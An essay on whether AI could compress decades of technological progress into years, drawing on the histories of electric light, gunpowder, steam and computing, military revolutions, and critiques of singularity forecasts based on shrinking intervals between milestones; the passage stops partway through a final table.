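# Can technological development be compressed into years or months? What the history of invention shows

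## What it means to compress technological development

Technological development runs from the discovery of a new method or device to its everyday use. Compressing it means making the same progress in much less time than it would take at the usual rate. Economists and historians have long studied how fast new technologies appear and how slowly they spread. Their findings are now relevant to the forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon fit decades of progress into a few years by doing research in place of people.

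MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought in Oxford, make the strongest recent version of this forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development "into years or months". They use a model of research effort to work out the case of a century of progress in a decade. To convey the pace, they replay the last hundred years ten times faster, starting in 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes late that year, and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

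Compressing technological development into years is a different forecast from compressing it into months. Fitting thirty years of progress into three years requires ten times the usual rate, while fitting it into six months requires sixty times that rate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will speed up biology and medicine roughly tenfold. In a passage quoted by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, he says these fields will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

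The opposing view is that AI will reshape economies over decades, as other major technologies have. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as Prospect magazine summarises them, expect AI to take decades to transform most fields even if the models keep improving quickly. Much of their disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse arises because the two pairs are describing different stages of the same process.

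### From invention to social effect

The history of electric light shows the stages well, partly because they lie so far apart.

An invention is the first working example of a technology or method. According to IEEE's *Electric Light Teacher Background* (2018), the English chemist Humphry Davy had an arc lamp as early as 1802. An arc lamp makes light by driving a current across a gap between two carbon rods. Davy's lamp worked, but hardly anyone had a use for it. Technics History's *Steam and Electricity, Part 1* (2023) dates real progress to the 1840s, when inventors in France and Britain switched from charcoal to slower-burning coke and added an electromagnet to keep the gap at the right width. Arc lamps could then burn for hours. They lit hotel lobbies and served as the rising sun in the opera *Le Prophète*, but they remained a novelty because batteries cost too much and ran down too soon.

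Innovation is turning an invention into a product or practice that people can use. Electric light needed a cheap supply of current as well as a better lamp. Thomas Edison began working on indoor lighting in 1878. According to the encyclopedia article *Electric Power and Light Industry*, he first studied the gaslight industry and concluded that a central station could serve many small lamps economically only if each lamp had a high electrical resistance. His team searched systematically for a suitable lamp and had one with a carbon filament by late 1879. The team also designed unusually efficient generators, and investors spent half a million dollars before the system succeeded commercially. Edison's Pearl Street station in lower Manhattan began supplying customers in September 1882. The US Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that after a month it had 59 customers, with about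 400 lamps.

Diffusion is the spread of an innovation through a population, an economy or the world. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* cites the economic historian Paul David's figure that 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. The newsletter Construction Physics puts the share of homes with electrical service at 68% by 1930, and the 1940 census found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes. Economists also measure an adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or sector. Diffusion can be very slow even after a short adoption lag. New York had a power station within three years of Edison's lamp, but most Americans waited decades more for electricity.

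The social effect, the change in how people live, work and produce, comes last. Some of it appeared early. The Census Bureau estimates that about 1,200 Americans worked as electricians in 1880 and about 15,000 in 1890; by 1920 there were 212,964. The effect on national output came much later, mainly through the electric motor in factories, a different product of the same technology.

The sequence is a simplification, because in practice the stages overlap. Engineers kept improving power stations while electricity spread, and better designs made Pearl Street obsolete so quickly that the company closed it in 1895, when nearly every American home still had no electric light. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traces the idea of invention followed by diffusion to anthropologists, who devised it to settle a controversy over how cultures change. Sociologists,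 economists and management scholars adopted it later.

### General-purpose and disruptive technologies

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists steam engines, semiconductors and the Internet. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) uses a stricter test with four criteria from the economists Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw. The technology must have wide scope for improvement, apply across a broad range of uses, have potential in a wide variety of products and processes, and strongly complement existing or future technologies, so that each makes the other more valuable. Electric motors, for instance, made it worth redesigning the whole factory.

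The two middle criteria are hard to tell apart, and many technologies pass the test. Lipsey and his co-authors include lasers, mass production and flexible manufacturing, and another economist adds chemical engineering. David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. This matters for any argument based on the pace of past revolutions, because applying a generous definition to recent decades will yield more revolutions in that period and shorter gaps between them.

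General-purpose technologies also tend to take a long time to produce economic gains. The IMF (2025), drawing on the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, reports that steam power's gains came only after 1830. The industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to affect it much overall, and employers had to bring workers into factories to get the full benefit.

"Disruptive technology" is a much looser term. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor who made it famous, used it for a narrow process, described in the World Economic Forum's *4 common misconceptions about disruption from Clay Christensen* (2015). A small company wins customers who will accept lower quality, usually for a lower price, and then moves up into the larger market until it displaces the established firms. Hutt (2016) notes that even Uber does not fit this definition, despite its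 impact on the taxi trade. Edison's light probably doesn't either, since he opened in New York's Financial District, among rich customers and investors. But few people use the term so strictly, and Christensen and his co-authors complain in *What is disruptive innovation* (2015) that many writers apply it whenever something shakes up an industry. In that loose sense, it means that a technology had large effects but doesn't specify how broadly or how fast they came.

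### Four claims about speed

People who expect compression, and people who doubt it, often run together four claims:

- The gaps between technological revolutions are shrinking.
- Inventors can develop a single technology very fast.
- The whole technological frontier, meaning the best available methods in all fields taken together, can advance very fast.
- New technology can transform a society very fast.

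Max Roser's *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) presents a timeline of shrinking gaps between technological advances: 2.4 million years between the first stone tools and the control of fire, several thousand years between agriculture, writing and the wheel, and 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing. Roser suggests that if AI comes to drive innovation, decades of change might happen within a year. The timeline makes that easier to imagine, but the suggestion rests on a separate argument that intelligence is the main driver of innovation and that machines may soon supply it. The gap between two technological revolutions also does not show how long either of them took, since two that begin ten years apart could each take fifty years to run their course.

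Rapid progress in one technology is weak evidence that all technologies could advance as quickly. Edison had bankers' money and a team with a single target. An investor or a government can speed up one project like this by drawing people and money from elsewhere, but that cannot work for every field at once unless the total research effort grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to provide that growth by serving as extra researchers. They expect more acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

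Edison's lamp also shows that a technology can develop quickly while society changes slowly. Edison had a working lamp within two years of taking up the problem, and a commercial power station in about four. Twenty years after the lamp, 97% of American homes still had no electric light. *Electric Power* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 2012) puts electric motors at less than 5% of the mechanical horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899. Further invention would have done little to speed up the spread of electricity, because much of the remaining work was building stations, laying wires and replacing equipment that still ran well.

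A fast frontier also does not guarantee a fast transformation. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves worry that people and institutions will fail to keep up. They argue that technology speeding up while people do not has the same effect as people slowing down, and they compare it to living through 1925–2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide to AI as Normal Technology, write that they expect slow effects even if AI's capabilities continue to advance rapidly. Both pairs could therefore be largely right, with the frontier advancing quickly and most of the economy following decades later.

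They still disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor think that obstacles outside the technology also limit how far AI can go by improving itself, though they grant that their thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. Slow diffusion also offers little reassurance about technologies that can have large effects with only one user. The atomic bomb changed world politics when a single government had it, so the decades that electric light took to reach ordinary homes are a poor guide to technologies of this kind.

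### Which clock to use

How long a technology took depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. The table gives four durations for American electrification, counting first from Davy's arc lamp and then from Edison's filament lamp.

| The clock stops at | Event | Years from 1802 | Years from 1879 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working device | Edison's lamp, 1879 | 77 | 0 |
| First useful product | Pearl Street station, 1882 | 80 | 3 |
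| Half of potential users (factories) | Electricity supplies just over half of factory power, 1919 | 117 | 40 |
| Half of potential users (homes) | Between 1899 (3%) and 1930 (68%) | 97–128 | 20–51 |
| Measurable effect on output | Productivity surge, 1919–1929 | 117–127 | 40–50 |

How quickly a technology seems to have developed depends on the start and end dates chosen. Electric light took three years if counted from 1879 to 1882, but more than a century if counted from 1802 to the 1920s, and both sets of dates are accurate. Words like "rapid" are no more reliable as a measure of speed. Devine (1983) finds that electric motors reached about 78% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, and calls this perhaps the "most rapid and complete" of energy transitions.

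The last row needs the most care. Economists look for an effect on output in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and factory electrification is a good candidate. But mass immigration from Europe had ended in the same period, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. David and Wright think that electrification and these changes in the labour market together produced the surge. The time a technology takes to affect output therefore depends on the whole economy as much as on the technology. In this case, the last row also switches from the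 lamp to the motor.

The same problem arises with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure: benchmark tests for new methods, "uplift" studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the deeper adaptation of organisations and laws. A rapid rise in one measure is weak evidence of a rise in the next. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the 100 million users ChatGPT reached in about two months, a figure enthusiasts often cite, were mostly people trying it out of curiosity, because two months is too short for people to have changed how they work. Electric light also started quickly. Pearl Street went from 59 customers to more than 500 by 1884, but fifteen years later only 3% of homes had electric light.

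## How long the gunpowder, industrial and digital revolutions took

Comparing electrification with other technological revolutions requires the same milestones for each, which here are the invention, the first practical use, wide use, and the first measurable effect. For steam, electricity and computing, that effect is faster productivity growth. Nobody recorded productivity in the Middle Ages, so the nearest equivalent for gunpowder is when cannon began to decide sieges.

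### Gunpowder

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre (potassium nitrate), sulphur and a source of carbon, usually charcoal. It came out of Chinese alchemy. *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu* (Needham, 1979) describes a Taoist text, mostly from the eighth or ninth century, whose author warned alchemists not to heat sulphur and saltpetre with honey. Some who tried it had scorched their hands and faces and even burned down their houses. Needham, a historian of Chinese science, suspects that someone made a similar mixture by accident around 650, but he puts the invention of gunpowder in the ninth century.

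Soldiers found a use for gunpowder within about a century. In 919 it served as the slow match that lit a flamethrower, and by about 950 they had the fire-lance, a tube on a pole that shot out flames for some five minutes. By 1000 they were starting to hurl gunpowder bombs from catapults. The first formulas appeared in a Chinese military encyclopedia in 1044. Powder of that period contained too little saltpetre for a destructive explosion, but by about 1230 makers had raised the proportion enough for armies in China to blow in city gates and walls. Needham dates the true gun, which has a metal barrel and a projectile that fills it, to around 1290. By his count, that was seven centuries after the first experiments, a pace he considered respectable for the Middle Ages.

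Knowledge of gunpowder reached Europe in the second half of the thirteenth century, and the English friar Roger Bacon wrote down a recipe in 1267. According to *Cavalry to Computer* (Krepinevich 1994), cannon began to appear on European battlefields in significant numbers some sixty years later, and took almost another century to change how wars were fought.

Europe may not have had significant numbers of cannon in the 1320s and 1330s. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers 1993) dates the earliest European pictures of a cannon to a manuscript of 1326, and the first sieges with guns to 1331 and 1333. Edward III of England had at least ten cannon for the siege of Calais in 1346, and his successor's armoury bought 87 between 1382 and 1388. The early guns were small and no more powerful than older siege engines, but they made a terrifying noise and were cheap. In 1353 a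 cannon cost a fifth as much as a springald, an older siege weapon. Cannon therefore spread for decades before they were much good at breaking walls.

The effect of guns on sieges grew slowly. At Berwick in 1333, English gunners fired over the walls and wrecked houses and churches, but the town held out until its food ran out. Rouen resisted heavy bombardment for nearly six months in 1418–19, and hunger again forced the surrender. In the early and middle 1420s, chroniclers began to report garrisons surrendering because guns had destroyed their defences. At Sainte-Suzanne, the Earl of Salisbury's bombards, very large cannon, fired day and night until the town walls came down.

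Even this was only the start of the change. The siege of Guise began in January 1424 and lasted more than a year. Harfleur held out for over three months in 1440 but surrendered after a seventeen-day bombardment in 1449. The French took about a hundred strongpoints in 1450, including several that had survived long sieges before. The University of Oxford's *The end of the Hundred Years' War, 1453* notes that by 1453 the French royal siege train had left England with only Calais.

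Rogers attributes the change to several improvements that came close together, between 1400 and 1430:

- Gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large guns from about one or one and a half times the diameter of the ball to three times or more. The gas then pushed the ball for longer, so it left the gun faster and flew straighter.
- Longer barrels also let gunners stop sealing each ball in with wet mud, which they had to leave to dry before firing. One gunner who managed three shots in a day had to make a pilgrimage to Rome, because people thought the devil had helped him.
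- Ironworkers began adding limestone during smelting and got more iron out of the same ore. With growing skill among gunsmiths, this cut the price of cannon by about a third.
- Powder makers switched to "corned" powder, which they mixed wet and dried into grains. It burned much faster, and it did not separate into its ingredients on the road.

New siege methods were probably less important. Historians have often credited the brothers Jean and Gaspard Bureau, who ran the French artillery from about 1440 and dug elaborate trenches to protect their guns. But Rogers notes that an account of the siege of Harfleur, written in 1416–17, describes much the same method. Henry V's army already knew how to approach a fortress, but its guns were too weak to take one.

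Guns continued to get cheaper for centuries. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, compared the prices of weapons with the cost of the labour and materials used to make them. If a weapon's price falls faster than the cost of its inputs, its makers must be getting more out of the same labour, metal and wood. Measured this way, productivity in making artillery grew by 1.4% a year in England between 1382 and 1439, and by 0.6% a year in France between 1463 and 1785. The productivity of the Frankfurt metalworkers who cast some of the first handguns grew by 3% a year from 1399 to 1431, mostly because they learned to use less copper. Costs halve in about 23 years at 3% a year and in more than a century at 0.6%.

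These rates were very high for the time, since productivity in large sectors of pre-industrial economies seldom grew by more than 0.1% a year over long periods. But the data are thin. When Hoffman measured against the price of spades instead, he got 2.4% a year for English artillery, from only ten price observations. His estimate for French muskets was 0.1%, too small to distinguish from no growth. Prices also miss most improvements in quality. Hoffman calculates that a French infantryman fired about one successful shot every five minutes in 1600 and two a minute in 1750, partly because every man carried a gun by then.

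### Steam and the industrial revolution

Steam power had a practical use from the beginning, when Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine. Half a century later, British steam engines were still doing little else. James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that Watt's engine burned 12.5 lb of coal to do work that took a Newcomen engine about 30 lb. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 lb by the mid-nineteenth century.

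Even after Watt's engine, steam took decades to overtake water power in Britain. In 1800 Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water. Steam caught up only in 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied about nine times as much power as water, but mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

Cost explains much of the delay. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to about £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, as mills moved to high-pressure engines. These needed stronger boilers, and textile mills could not use them economically until engineers developed the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers tried harder to raise the pressure after 1850, when physicists explained why higher pressure saved fuel. Crafts attributes the wait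 to the time people needed to understand what steam could do when science was still fairly primitive.

Crafts measured the economic effect using growth accounting, which divides growth in output among its sources. For steam, he added the growth in the stock of engines and railways per worker to the fall in the cost of providing steam power and rail transport. The table gives the results in percentage points of annual growth in British output per worker.

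| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to British growth during the decades usually called the industrial revolution. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, and about two-thirds of that peak came from railways. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's national output. Without railways, the peak would fall after 1870, when stationary engines contributed most. Including railways seems reasonable, since the early ones could not have run without steam.

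In the 2003 paper, Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. These figures fit the beginning and end of the 1850–1870 peak.

Growth accounting of this kind leaves out spillovers, meaning gains in other industries that nobody paid the engine makers for. Including them would probably make steam's effect look larger but later. Crafts expects that most spillovers came after 1850, when better engines gave factories smoother power and let them grow. One such engine, the American Corliss, was first installed in Britain in 1861. An earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), tested an extreme assumption by crediting steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which added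 only 0.22 percentage points a year.

The industrial revolution was also much broader than steam. Inventors developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. Total factor productivity in Britain did not grow between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 0.3% a year until 1831 and by 0.75% a year over the next four decades. Growth accelerated slowly, and steam accounts for only part of the acceleration.

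Mokyr (2001), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, puts the turning point at about 1820. He argues that every burst of invention before 1750, including firearms, eventually petered out because people knew that a technique worked but not why. Progress could also have stalled after the famous machines of 1760–1800. He thinks the crucial difference was that improvements kept coming after 1820, as engineers and scientists came to understand the principles behind their machines. These included the high-pressure engine, the hot blast for making iron and the telegraph. On both Mokyr's dating and Crafts's, more than half a century passed between the best-known inventions and a clear change in economic growth.

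### Computing

Researchers at Bell Laboratories built the first transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier, in December 1947. Electronic computers at the time ran on vacuum tubes, which were bulky and burned out. Manufacturers put transistors into hearing aids, radios and computers during the 1950s. In 1971 Intel began selling a microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on a single chip and led to the personal computer.

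The economic results seemed disappointing at first. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by only about 1.4% a year between 1974 and 1990, despite heavy spending on computers. Economists call this mismatch the Solow productivity paradox. Growth rose to 2.4% a year in 1996–2001 and stayed high until about 2004.

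Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon. He applied the same growth accounting to computing, using Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates for the United States. In the later version, which he used in 2003, information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That was half of all productivity growth in those years, and nearly twice what steam added at its peak. Growth looked poor to Solow because the rest of the economy was contributing so little. Between 1996 and 2001, the technology's contribution was about 1.8 points a year.

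The comparison somewhat overstates computing's contribution relative to steam's. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine twice as powerful at the same price counts as a price cut, but no such adjustment exists for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this raises computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points in total. Without the adjustment, computing still contributed about half a point a year before 1990, more than steam ever did. The method also measures a gross contribution. Without computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other useful equipment, so growth would not have been lower by the full amount.

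### The four revolutions compared

The next table puts these dates together with those for electricity. The last column counts from the invention to the measurable effect.

| Technology | Invention | First practical use | Wide use | Measurable effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Ninth century, China | 919, lighting a flamethrower | Late fourteenth century, Europe | 1420s–1430s, guns decide sieges | More than 500 |
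| Steam | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1712, pumping a mine | 1830, level with water power in Britain | 1850–1870, peak effect on British productivity | 138–158 |
| Electricity | 1879, Edison's lamp | 1882, Pearl Street station | 1919, half of American factory power | 1919–1929, productivity surge in American factories | 40–50 |
| Computing | 1947, transistor | 1950s, radios and computers | 1980s, American offices | 1995–2004, faster American productivity growth | 48–57 |

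The gaps between the inventions shrink quickly. Roughly 860 years separate gunpowder from Newcomen's engine if gunpowder dates from the middle of the ninth century. Edison's lamp came 167 years after the engine, and the transistor came 68 years after the lamp. The gaps between the measurable effects shrink from over 400 years to 69, then grow slightly to 76. Revolutions dated by their effects therefore appear to have stopped coming faster some time in the nineteenth century.

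Neither pattern is very secure, because with only three gaps, changing a single date can reverse the trend. If electricity is counted from Davy's arc lamp of 1802, the last two gaps between inventions are 90 and 145 years, so the interval grows. Mokyr would start later, in 1819, when the Danish physicist Hans Oersted noticed that an electric current moved a compass needle and the useful science of electricity took off. If steam's effect is dated from 1830, when its contribution first became appreciable, and computing's from the 1970s, the gaps between effects are about 89 and 55 years, so the interval shrinks.

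The revolutions got shorter, at least up to electricity. Gunpowder took more than five centuries from invention to decisive effect, steam about a century and a half, and electricity about 40 years. Computing took slightly longer than electricity if measured from the transistor to the surge of 1995, but only 24 years if measured from the microprocessor. If its effect began in the 1970s, computing was the fastest of the four. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects after a lag, and that the lag was substantial for steam and electricity.

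Some of this shortening comes from the choice of places. The gunpowder row begins in China and ends in France, so it includes the centuries before Europeans knew of gunpowder. About 155 years passed between Bacon's recipe and the sieges of the 1420s, which is close to the figure for steam. Each of the other rows covers only the leading country, Britain for steam and the United States for electricity and computing. The wide-use column also mixes measures. It uses a share of horsepower for steam and a share of factory power for electricity, while the 1980s date for computing is a rough judgement.

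The revolutions also overlapped more than the dates suggest, because each new technology arrived while people were still learning to use the old one. French gunmakers were still improving their productivity in 1785, sixteen years after Watt's patent. Stationary steam engines made their largest contribution to British growth between 1870 and 1910, and Edison opened his power station during that period. Electricity contributed little at the time. Crafts finds that before the 1920s it added only about half as much to American growth as computing did before 1995. It caught up when factories gave each machine its own motor, a change that accounts for nearly half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

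### Military revolutions

Krepinevich counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. The first was the rise of infantry, when English archers and Swiss pikemen learned to beat armoured cavalry in open battle. The second was siege artillery. Later ones include heavy guns on sailing ships, Napoleon's mass armies, the railway and the rifle, and the tanks and aircraft carriers of the years between the world wars. Nuclear weapons are the most recent complete revolution.

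In his definition, a military revolution happens when armed forces put new technologies into many of their systems and also change how they fight and organise. The result is a dramatic rise in effectiveness, often tenfold or more. He names four elements:

- technological change;
- systems development, which turns the technology into working weapons and equipment;
- operational innovation, meaning new ways of fighting;
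- organisational adaptation, such as new kinds of unit.

Krepinevich argues that a military revolution requires new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of fighting and changes in organization, and that none of these is enough by itself. In the American Civil War, as he describes it, both sides quickly exploited the railway and the telegraph but took years to see that rifles had made Napoleonic tactics suicidal. At Cambrai in November 1917, the British sent nearly 500 tanks forward with aircraft and broke the German front within hours, but they had no plans to exploit the breakthrough, and many of the tanks broke down. More than twenty years passed before Germany combined tanks, aircraft and radio into the fast-moving attacks of 1939 and 1940. The French army failed to adapt even after seeing the German campaign in Poland.

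Krepinevich applied the same test to the Gulf War of 1991, which many observers considered a revolution. American aircraft dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as in a single air campaign over Southeast Asia in 1972. The technology was two decades old, and American forces had not greatly changed their doctrine or organisation. He judged that a revolution had begun but was still at an early stage.

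The time these changes took varied widely. The shift from wooden sailing ships to dreadnoughts, the steel battleships with turbine engines and all-big-gun armament, took about fifty years. Developing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, along with the doctrine and organisations to go with them, took about fifteen. Krepinevich says there is no common transition period. The pace depends on the four elements, how fiercely the major powers compete, and what each hopes to gain.

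Two examples are too few to show that military revolutions are speeding up, and one of the oldest took slightly less time than the naval transition more than five centuries later. Rogers traces the infantry revolution from the Flemish victory at Courtrai in 1302 to the English victory at Crécy in 1346, a span of 44 years. Infantry was cheap to equip and quick to train, whereas a battle fleet needed shipyards, steelworks and enormous budgets. Nuclear weapons had exceptional government backing from the start.

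Krepinevich's periods also measure something different from those in the table above. They cover the change from one way of fighting to another, but not the years between an invention and its first serious military use. By that measure the artillery revolution took only a few decades, although gunpowder was already more than five centuries old.

Historians disagree about how many military revolutions there have been. MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray count five since about 1618, according to an essay by John Morris for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They reserve the term for changes that remake whole societies and states, and treat the medieval cases as forerunners. Their list includes the French Revolution, which was not a technology, because it allowed France to raise mass armies. Morris sorts the five into two eras of warfare, with the break between 1914 and 1945. The average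 interval between military revolutions therefore depends heavily on which count one uses.

A long list of revolutions may not add much independent evidence about the pace of technology. Krepinevich regards all the military revolutions of the past two centuries as spin-offs of the Industrial and Scientific Revolutions. The railway, for example, changed both British productivity and the movement of armies, so counting its military and economic effects as separate revolutions would count the same technology twice.

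## Predicting the next revolution from shrinking intervals

Several writers have tried to date the next great transition by extending the series of past ones. Their lists include many more events than the four revolutions compared above, and some go back to the origin of the Milky Way. In all of them, the events get closer together towards the present. If the intervals shrink in a regular pattern, it should be possible to calculate a date for the next event.

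### How the argument works

The argument has four steps:

1. List the major transitions in history, with dates.
2. Measure each milestone interval, the time between one event on the list and the next.
3. Find that each interval is a roughly constant fraction of the one before.
4. Assume that the fraction will stay the same, and extend the series.

Suppose each interval is half as long as the last, and the latest was 40 years. The next event is then due in 20 years, the one after it 10 years later, then 5 years, 2.5 years and so on. These intervals add up to only 40 years, because each one is half of the time left. Infinitely many events would therefore happen before a fixed date.

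The Russian physicist Alexander Panov wrote this as a formula, which Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reproduces:

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of event number n, and t* is the limit, the date that the series approaches but never reaches. T is the time from event number 0 to the limit, and α is the factor by which the intervals shrink. In the example above, α is 2. Subtracting one date from the next gives the interval after event n:

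tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (T/αⁿ)(1 − 1/α)

T/αⁿ is the time left before the limit, so every interval takes up the same fraction of the time left. The intervals still to come add up to T/αⁿ, a finite number of years.

Many of these writers call the limit a singularity, the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Here the quantity is the number of milestones per year, which is 1 divided by the interval between them. Since the interval shrinks in proportion to the time left before the limit, the number of milestones per year equals a constant divided by the time left. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, and the fitted curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth, such as a sum of money that doubles every ten years, gets very large but never becomes infinite.

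### The main versions

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the argument in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he dated the singularity to 2045. Some of his charts used milestones collected by the physicist Theodore Modis. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains that he took events from thirteen sources and grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, dated 1995, combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang and used the other 27.

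Kurzweil called the trend exponential. Korotayev, who works at HSE University in Moscow, converted the intervals into rates and found that a hyperbola fits them much better:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

In this formula t is the year, and the limit is 2029. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dividing 1 by the rate gives the interval, which was about 1,000 years in 29 CE, 100 years in 1829 and 14 years in 2000. At the end of 2026 it is one year. Read literally, the curve implies that about two months before the limit, changes as important as the Industrial Revolution would arrive a month apart.

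Panov compiled his list without knowing of Modis's. It starts with the origin of life four billion years ago and ends with the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev compared the two men's references and found none in common. Modis relied on Western scientists, whereas 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works. The lists also differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, few of which match.

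Even so, Korotayev's fit to Panov's list produced almost the same curve, with a limit of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Panov's own calculation had given an α of 2.67 and a limit of 2004. Changing the fitting method therefore moved the limit by 23 years, even though the events were practically the same.

The German AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber uses a simpler scheme in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He sets the limit at about 2040 and counts back from it in human lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. He places the Internet and personal computers half a lifetime before 2040, the society that emerged after World War II one lifetime before, and the second industrial revolution two lifetimes before. Writing comes at 64 lifetimes, agriculture at 128, and the spread of modern humans from Africa at 512, or about 41,000 years.

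Schmidhuber's halving pattern is easy to fit to history because he allows each date an error of around 10% and puts many developments into a single entry. The entry at eight lifetimes, which works out at 1400, covers the Mongol Empire, the invention of guns, the Renaissance and the Reformation. These span some three centuries, so it would be hard to choose a date in that period that missed them all.

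### Events since 2000

The last milestone Kurzweil used was the Internet, in 1995. By Korotayev's formula, the next four should have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026, each as important as the steam engine.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) adds only one milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023. It came 28 years after the previous milestone, compared with 45 years between the two before it, so the intervals kept shrinking. But the formula predicted an interval of about 17 years, and three more milestones by now.

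The forecast is hard to check because nobody has specified in advance how large a change must be to count as a milestone. A supporter could find the missing milestones by dividing AI into several, such as image recognition, chatbots and agents. But someone could equally divide the Industrial Revolution into the steam engine, the spinning machine and the railway, which would add milestones to the earlier part of the list too.

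Modis also ran his own test, assuming that all the milestones were equally important and that the "complexity" each one added was inversely proportional to the time until the next. He then fitted two curves. In one, the intervals kept shrinking by a constant factor, as in Panov's formula. The other was bell-shaped, so the intervals would shrink at first and later grow longer.

The constant-factor curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis judged that none of the five had happened. The bell-shaped curve missed by less. It predicted the next two milestones for 2033 and 2078, but Modis dates the arrival of AI to ten years before the first of these. After adding AI and revising his list of milestones, he now expects the next one in 2050–2052 and the one after it in 2085–2092.

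Schmidhuber did somewhat better. He noticed that the intervals between breakthroughs in computing had roughly halved: the first mechanical calculator came in 1623, Charles Babbage's plans for a programmable computer in the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working computers between 1931 and 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. He concluded that the next radical change should appear by 2015. Schmidhuber (2007) dated the next entry on his longer list to around 2020. The advances in neural networks of the early 2010s would fit the earlier date, and Modis's date for AI is close to the later one. Both are reasonable matches, but one success is weak evidence for a law of history when the dates can be chosen so freely.

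Even a correct date would not show what the next change would be. Modis reports that one of his sources, the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, supplied two future milestones without dates. Boyer expected human activities to devastate species and the environment, and then humans to disappear. Modis's own suggestions included nanotechnology, a human mission to Mars and teleportation.

### Three revolutions and one ratio

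The same method can be tried on just the gunpowder, industrial and digital revolutions. Dividing the second gap between them by the first gives a ratio, and multiplying the second gap by that ratio gives the predicted time from the digital revolution to the next one. The table shows the results for three sets of dates.

| Dates used | Gunpowder | Industrial | Digital | Gaps (years) | Ratio | Next revolution | Limit |
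|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the effect | 1420 | 1780 | 1970 | 360, 190 | 0.53 | 2070 | 2182 |
| Height of the effect | 1420 | 1860 | 1995 | 440, 135 | 0.31 | 2036 | 2055 |
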